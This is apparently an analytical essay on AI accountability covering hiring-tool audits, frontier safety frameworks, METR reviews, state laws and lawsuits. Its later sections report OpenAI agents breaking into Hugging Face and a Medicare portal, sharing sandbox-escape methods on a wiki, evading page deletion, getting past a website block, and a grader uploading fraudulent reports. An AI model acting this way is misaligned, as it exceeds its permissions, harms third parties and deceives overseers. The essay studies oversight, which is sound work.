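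Another employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and then taken it down. It did not answer the researchers' questions, so it is unclear whether it stopped using the tool in the city or only stopped publishing the result. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. That is plausible and consistent with these two cases, but neither case shows an employer or a developer making a tool fairer because of an audit's findings.

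Successive audits of the same tool could provide better evidence if they showed whether the tool had changed. Gerchick and colleagues could match 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 to a report for 2024, but the audits lacked version numbers or anything else that would show such changes. If the screening tool's ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.90 between the two, the developer might have fixed it, different people might have applied, or the auditor might have used different records. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Some of the 2024 reports even appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. Requiring a version number and a list of changes would cost employers almost nothing.

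A comparison with places outside the city would help separate the law's effect from everything else that changed. Suppose the hospital group uses the same kind of tool at its branches in New York City and New Jersey. Between 2022 and 2025, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's rises from 0.70 to 0.80 in the city and from 0.71 to 0.76 in New Jersey. Both ratios may have risen because the developer released a better version. Only the difference between the two increases, 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, could be credited to the law, and only if nothing else had affected the two places differently. If the developer fixed the tool for all its customers because of the New York audits, the comparison would understate the law's effect, since applicants in New Jersey would have benefited too.

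Employers have the records for such a study, but the law does not require them to publish results from before 2023 or from other places. The city might be able to obtain some of this data. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city to study the effects of automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools "on employees" and publish a report. If the researchers interpret "employees" literally, they will leave out the applicants whom the tools rejected.

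## Whether frontier developers' safety frameworks limit what they release

New York City's audit law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The companies that build the most capable AI models have set passing scores for themselves in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Both deal with catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the sabotage of computer networks. They don't cover hiring discrimination, so they wouldn't help the women who applied to be porters even if the screening tool ran on one of these companies' models.

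### From a dangerous capability to a release decision

A developer first names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. It then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which ordinary safeguards are no longer enough. Engineers could test whether a model breaks into 20 of 40 practice networks, but a threshold like "severe cyber risk" would be too vague to test.

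The developer tests its models at intervals during training, so it needs an alarm set below the threshold of 20 networks. If earlier models gained up to 8 networks between tests, the alarm should go off at 12, the lowest score from which a model could reach 20 by the next test. The alarm works only if progress doesn't speed up and the testers get the model's best work out of it, which a criminal with better tools might do more successfully. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the results less reliable.

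A model that reaches a framework's warning threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask and tighter security against theft of the model. A good framework states in advance how strong these safeguards must be. Suppose the developer requires its filters to stop at least 99% of attempts at misuse. By the rule of three, its red team would have to fail 300 times in a row before the developer could claim this with 95% confidence, and the claim would cover only the kinds of attack the team had tried.

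Someone then decides whether to release the model, offer it to a few customers, wait for better safeguards or stop training. Afterwards the developer revises the framework based on what it has learned. Developers need this freedom because nobody can foresee every danger, but it also lets them move a threshold that their next model is about to cross.

### What twelve companies wrote down

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks to examine how much they commit the companies to (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

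| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The widest gap is in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who can object. Companies could close much of it without scientific advances, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role close to a dedicated risk executive. The highest score for risk analysis was lower, but this is easier to excuse because nobody has yet worked out how to do parts of it.

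Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed beforehand. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without such a measure, it is much harder to show that a company took on too much risk than to show that the screening tool's developer broke its own rule, which anyone with the data can check by comparing a ratio with 0.8.

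Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" that let them avoid decisive steps like pausing development. They conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than as commitments that outsiders can hold it to. A safety team can use a statement like "we will develop mitigations" to decide what to work on, but a regulator can hardly hold the company to it, since almost any conduct would be consistent with it.

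The scores apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers gave credit for the presence of a commitment without judging its quality. They also scored the companies against an ideal that SaferAI had helped to write. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would give different marks, though probably not on internal audit.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

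In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace. It now separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

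Whether this is right depends on how competitors would react. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a fourth, more careful one has a 1% chance, for a total of about 7%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6%. If the other three take over its customers and hurry, and their chances rise to 2.5% each, the total rises to about 7.5%. With these numbers, a pause increases the total risk if the others' risk rises by more than about a sixth. Nobody has measured how much their risk would rise, and a pause might also lower it by persuading governments to act.

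Critics replied that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when rivals keep going, since a company has little need for one when everyone else has stopped. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about several other companies, which measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released. If every developer does this, each can lower its standards a little because the others have.

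Anthropic suffered no visible penalty. It had made the promise to the public, and no forum in Bovens's sense could hold the company to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, seven months later, a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic planning for a stock-market valuation above $2tn.

Anthropic now publishes long reports on the risks its models pose. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: models that pursue goals of their own in high-stakes settings, models that automate AI research, and models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. It also lists changes to the thresholds for the last two since the previous report. This is an improvement, because Stelling and colleagues had complained that some companies weakened their commitments without explaining why. But changing a threshold,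 whether to make it stricter or looser, makes it harder to tell if a company would have had to act under the old one.

### OpenAI slows down Astra

The clearest case of a framework affecting a model came in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and that it was pausing some of the work. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. Models at the lower level, "High", need safeguards before release, and models at the higher level, "Critical", also need them during development. OpenAI slowed down without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous, which is how an alarm set below a threshold should work.

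Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested the environments in which it runs them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, although smaller runs and evaluations continued. The company also planned to expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning and put more work into alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety.

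It is harder to say how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to preliminary evidence about Astra and to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during an internal test. OpenAI would probably have tightened its test environments after that incident even without a framework. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of the framework's influence, because OpenAI kept it in place after the two-week repair was over.

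The delay was also short, as OpenAI had released Astra by the autumn. The framework may still have worked, since its purpose is to make a developer add safeguards, not to keep models off the market for good. But OpenAI itself decided that Astra might be dangerous, chose the safeguards and judged when they were good enough. Earlier warnings appear to have had less effect. Basu cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

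Governments can limit a release independently of a developer's safety framework. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic earlier in 2026 not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. This does not count as a case of a framework limiting a release, because the request came from officials and not from a threshold in Anthropic's policy.

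### Claims that outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), 59 researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks argued that AI developers should make verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on whether they are true. "We take security seriously" doesn't qualify, because no evidence could count against it. A claim such as "Astra broke into 9 of the 40 networks on 3 August" is verifiable if someone else can see the test records or repeat the test.

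"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) compares AI with air travel, where passengers trust the inspectors, laws and technical standards around an aircraft manufacturer rather than its advertised concern for safety. The paper makes ten recommendations for building similar safeguards around AI. Four concern institutions: outside audits, red teams, rewards for people who report flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents. Three concern software, including audit trails that record how a system was built and used. The other three concern hardware and computing power, including chips that can prove which program they are running and public funding for academics to repeat companies' experiments.

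Brundage and colleagues wrote that some important claims cannot be checked, and that even perfect checking would not be enough unless governments and standards bodies gave developers a reason to act in the public interest. They treated verification as a way to make accountability possible. Four years later, the NTIA described a similar chain from information to consequences.

One of the hardware ideas has now been tried. An evaluator usually has to send a company the test questions, and the company could then train its next model on them. The company could hand over the model instead, but that would give away its most valuable property. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. Secure hardware confirmed which code was running, and Google could hide only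 agreed parts of that code. The pilot removed one of the standard excuses for refusing an outside test, although it could not verify everything and AVERI had to trust Google for part of the process.

### What METR could see

Most outside checking of frontier developers is less technical. An evaluator reads a company's account of its own risks, asks for evidence and publishes an opinion. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the testing team at ARC, is the main organisation doing this. In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), alongside METR's review of it. In the report, the company put the risk from its models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier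 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

These reviews can make a company's claims more accurate. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to change the public text to match the later version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's reports in much the same way. But Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6, so correcting its report could not limit that release.

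In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers assessed the claim in Anthropic's August report that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models' behavior. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

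The risk that a model causes a catastrophe is roughly the product of three probabilities: that it is able to cause one, that it would try to if it were able, and that nobody would stop it if it tried.

risk = *P*(able) × *P*(tries) × *P*(not stopped)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose these probabilities are 1%, 10% and 50%. The risk is then 0.05%. It is low mainly because the first number is low, and that number rises as developers make models more capable. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two numbers stay the same, the risk becomes 2.5%, which is fifty times higher. To keep it at 0.05%, the developer would need better training and monitoring to cut the product of the other two numbers from 5% to 0.1%. Anthropic's own argument is far more detailed, with eight separate claims, but there too, a finding that risk is low because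 a model is weak doesn't carry over to a stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic, but a less scrupulous company could use the same right to suppress unfavourable reviews without readers knowing they existed. The pymetrics auditors had a stronger position because the company could not stop them from publishing unfavourable findings.

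Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff can now use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. They have company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The first results came in November and included a disagreement about whether Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. What a developer must do next depends on whether a threshold has been crossed, so a framework gives much less protection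 if only the developer can check.

The public cannot judge who was right. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable and may justify the redactions, since rivals would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But readers now have to trust METR rather than Anthropic.

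| Check | What the outsiders worked from | What the company could keep from readers |
|---|---|---|
| AVERI's test of Gemini, August 2026 | Their own secret questions, run on Google's model | The model and agreed parts of the code |
| METR on misaligned models, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review, though it withheld nothing |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | The internal report and extensive private data | Confidential evidence, but METR could disclose that it was missing |

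Trusting METR is still an improvement, because METR does not sell the models, but it depends on developers for access and no one has to follow its advice. How reassuring this is also depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with costly stands and a fairly strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He argues that Anthropic could probably make advanced AI safe if doing so mostly requires care and good management. If it is much harder than that, the outlook is bleak for everyone, and a better-run framework would do little to change it.

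### Promises that become duties

Until recently, a developer could break its own safety framework without breaking the law. California changed this with SB 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models they use internally as well as those they release, which is sensible given that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can be fined up to $1m for each violation of its own framework, although the law is still unclear on what counts as a violation.

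New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Much of it is based on California's law, but it is stricter in some respects.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Revenue above $500m and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| The framework must describe | The developer's approach | The developer's measures in detail |
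| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |

Suppose the developer with the 40 practice networks publishes its own rule that a model reaching 12 must have stronger safeguards before release. In 2024 it could have ignored the rule without legal penalty. In California it now risks a fine if a model scores 13 and it releases the model without those safeguards.

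A law that enforces whatever companies write gives them a reason to commit to less, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to act at 12. According to Ramakrishnan, fear of lawsuits similarly gives companies a reason to investigate less. New York's requirement for detail works against this incentive. Its developers must also review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could still move its alarm from 12 to 16, but it would have to explain why in public by that deadline.

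Neither state forbids the release of a dangerous model. The New York legislature's original bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m after that. The governor's negotiators had the ban removed and the penalties cut, leaving a law that mostly requires developers to disclose information.

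The fines are also tiny for companies of this size. A $1m penalty is one two-millionth of the valuation in Anthropic's leaked prospectus, and delaying a major model by a week would surely cost more. If these laws change what developers release, it will more likely be because executives dislike signing public statements that an employee could later show to be false. Courts may add to the pressure. Victims cannot sue under New York's act, but someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and her lawyer would want to show the jury that the developer had published a safety rule and then ignored it.

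The European Union gives developers less freedom to choose their own standard. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and July's postponement of the rules for hiring tools did not affect these duties. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. A framework that repeatedly qualifies its commitments with "as appropriate" might satisfy California's requirements but not the code's. The AI Office, which can impose fines, also fits Bovens's definition of a forum better than anything else in this field. But because the framework goes to the regulator, the public may find it hard to tell how closely anyone has read it.

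### The White House accord

The US federal government has preferred voluntary agreements with AI developers to legal requirements. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets developers submit their most capable models for government review before release but doesn't require them to. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a return to the earlier policy. The order also calls for classified tests of AI models, according to a summary published with the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. In August the leading companies met officials at the White House and left with a voluntary framework for their most capable models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports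 that the government did not publish the framework, which annoyed smaller developers.

Secrecy makes sense for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, since the questions could be dangerous, but less so for the rules about who submits a model, when, and what happens if it does badly. Outsiders cannot verify a company's claim that it passed a secret review under secret rules.

On 29 September the president and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all took part. Trump published the text on his social network, Truth Social. It is two pages long, and one of those pages consists of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

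1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
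4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

This fills some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues had found a year earlier, especially on internal audit. The accord calls for an internal audit team, an external auditor and a board committee that hears from both. The committee could also be a real forum, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. Six competitors have therefore agreed, on paper, to a form of internal accountability that few developers had described in their frameworks.

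The accord does not cover thresholds, however, and creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate, because a developer could set up all four layers and still have no rule about which models it will hold back.

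The four layers also report within the company. As Mascellino describes them, the outside auditor's findings go to the board committee, whose directors owe their duties to the company. If the auditor discovered that a developer had released a model past its own threshold, it would have to tell the directors. The accord does not require anyone to tell the public, the government or the companies that had already built products on the model.

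## Whether exposure and lawsuits change AI systems after harm

Outsiders usually learn about a fault in an AI system when a researcher publishes test results, a victim sues, or the company discloses it. Supporters of accountability after harm expect this exposure to improve later versions. The clearest early evidence comes from face analysis, where researchers tested the same products before and after publicly naming their makers.

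### Naming the companies

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other), so a program could score well on them while doing badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates by sex and skin type. They published each company's results by name: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++.

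In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the first audit's photographs through the products in August 2018 and added two companies. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it.

| Company | Named in first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | Error for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
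| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance cannot explain drops in error this large. The named companies also improved most on this group, where their poor results had embarrassed them, although it had the most room for improvement.

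The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because the first audit didn't measure their products, so they could have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Amazon's error rate in August 2018 was close to those of IBM and Megvii before they were publicly named, which is evidence against the whole industry having improved together. But two companies are a small comparison group, and the three that improved knew which photographs a second audit would probably use.

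A follow-up, *Saving Face* (2020), helps with the first problem, because by then the re-test had publicly named Amazon too. Amazon had since released an updated product, and the gap between its best and worst groups on this task was 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for Microsoft. Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not tested, had a gap of 19.10 points. The follow-up used photographs of celebrities, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Still, after the re-test named it, Amazon went from among the worst performers to near the best, much as the first three companies had.

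The same follow-up found large gaps in the audited companies' systems on other face-analysis tasks. The companies had fixed what the audits measured but left similar faults elsewhere. The screening tool's developer would do the same if it fixed nursing assistants' scores after a complaint but never checked porters' scores.

Larger changes came later, but their causes are harder to separate. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a national law. All three made their announcements during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits only partly explain them. When Microsoft updated its Responsible AI Standard in 2022, it also announced that it would retire the feature that guesses a person's sex.

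Buolamwini and Gebru could run photographs through the products without the companies' cooperation, because anyone could pay to use them. But someone rejected for a porter's job cannot run CVs through the hospital's screening tool, and may have to sue to find out how it works.

### Three lawsuits

Three American suits have done the most to test whether people harmed by AI products can make the companies answer in court.

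| Suit | Claim | Status | Product change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 2024 | A chatbot's defective design contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 | Warnings and a suicide-helpline notice, October 2024; separate model for teenagers, December 2024; no open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025 | ChatGPT's defective design contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Courts had not settled OpenAI's liability for such deaths by November 2026 | Parental controls, September 2025 |
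| *Mobley v. Workday*, February 2023 | Screening software discriminated by race, age and disability | A judge let the age claim proceed as a group action in May 2025 | None that Workday appears to have linked to the suit |

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, announced its first changes the same week that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. Engineers rarely design, build and test a safety feature in a week, so the company had probably started work earlier, and the suit at most hurried the release.

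Character.AI's biggest change, the ban on open-ended chat for minors, came a year later. By then a federal judge had allowed most of Garcia's case to continue, including her claim that the app was a defective product. Other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from companies that offer companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on such chatbots. To explain the ban, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's suit had generated much of the news coverage and she had campaigned for new laws, so the suit very probably contributed to the ban, though no one can say whether the company would have imposed it without the suit.

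Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions both the lawsuits over minors' deaths and serious revenue problems. Bankruptcy changes what a company sells, but it is a poor way to make a product safer because, as Shavell's model predicts, a company with nothing left to lose has little reason to fear another lawsuit.

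The evidence about cause is slightly better in the Raine case. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published a post promising parental controls. OpenAI said it had planned to say more after its next major update, but spoke sooner because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. This is evidence that publicity about the harm changed when OpenAI made the announcement. It does not establish that OpenAI would otherwise have left the controls out, or that the controls have prevented any deaths.

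The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the company could detect the danger but had no effective procedure for acting on it, and parental controls alone would not fix that. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco courtroom in November who did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

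Derek Mobley's suit against Workday is the closest to the screening tool. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 the judge ruled that he could sue Workday as an agent of those employers, so applicants may be able to sue companies that sell hiring software as well as the employers that use it. A year later she ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features, which applicants could not have found out on their own. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, which makes it awkward for the company to announce a fix.

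A settlement can make it much clearer why a company changes its products. According to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*, Meta agreed in August 2026, during a trial over harm to minors, to pay up to $17.1bn and to reform Facebook and Instagram. The case concerned social media rather than AI products, but the reforms are part of the deal, so the states know why Meta is making them and can ask for evidence that it has. Garcia and Character.AI did not publish the terms of their settlement.

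State governments may want something similar from OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week in October. Many of the states' accusations resemble those Meta had just settled.

### OpenAI's 19 incidents

OpenAI has also published an unusually detailed account of its own models' misbehaviour. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 incidents in which a model ignored instructions or acted without authorisation, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Forlini dates the earliest to January, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) had already reported one from the previous October.

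OpenAI found many of the incidents by searching old records after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) describes a search of about 50 petabytes of records using 7,000 advanced chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, which human investigators then examine. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including some where it could not tell whether the information its models had accessed was meant to be public.

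The search was possible only because OpenAI had kept the records. A month of it costs at least $15m, which a small developer could not afford. OpenAI admits in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

How quickly OpenAI disclosed an incident depended partly on how it classified the incident. Earlier in the year, a group of its agents had used a German programming wiki to share information and ways of escaping their test environments. When a moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had regarded the episode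 as another case of the misalignment it had already documented, not as a security incident.

On 16 September OpenAI announced a procedure for such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was doing this voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards.

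The deadlines are an improvement, but complex cases involving third parties get a slower track with no fixed deadline, even though those are the cases where someone outside the company most needs to know. Delaying publication can be sensible because the details might help attackers, but it is much harder to justify not telling the victim promptly.

### A grader that rewarded the break-in

One of the incidents shows how a system can learn the wrong lesson from harm. According to Forlini, an internal model tried to get data from a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and the website blocked its request. The model's written reasoning questioned several times whether getting round the block was ethical, but the model did so and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. A second model graded the resulting answers, marking some wrong and others right.

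During training, such grades determine which behaviour becomes more common. Suppose a model tries 100 research tasks and gets past a website's block on 20 of them. If the grader checks only the answer, the model earns full marks for those 20 tasks, and the next version will probably attempt more break-ins. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that this kind of reward lay behind the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, detecting harm is part of both building a model and answering for it, because harmful behaviour the developer misses may carry over into the next version.

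OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, strengthened its security and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic. These repairs address the right faults, but the public evidence for them is mostly OpenAI's own description, and there have been more incidents. TechSpot mentions another containment failure, after which OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. These later incidents may have had different causes, so they don't prove that the repairs failed, but they are a good reason to have someone outside OpenAI test the repairs.

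Counting recorded incidents will not show whether the repairs work, because the count also depends on how many incidents the company notices. Suppose the repairs cut the true number of incidents from 20 a month to 10, while better monitoring raises the share that OpenAI notices from 10% to 60%. The recorded number would then triple, from two to six. A company that stopped monitoring would record fewer incidents even if its models had not improved.

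### The Medicare portal

The best-documented of these incidents took place in Australia. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released at a senator's request.

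| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national security officials find out | 92 |

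OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The first delay was a monitoring failure, but the second is harder to excuse because OpenAI's security team had already recorded the incident. OpenAI sent its message at 2.42am to the agency's inbox for public tip-offs and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. The Australian government then took more than a week to tell its own senior officials.

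OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the AI agent accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The direct harm was therefore slight. But the agency could not fix a vulnerability it did not know about, and anyone else could have found it during those 83 days.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response to the breach. The government has since set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and gained another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. The breach has clearly changed Australian politics, but its effect on OpenAI's models is less clear. The company was already making repairs after the Hugging Face incident and would probably have made most of them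 without the breach.

### The school in Minab

Everyone agrees that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal in Australia. But people still disagree about whether AI was at fault at all when a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab this year. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

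Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

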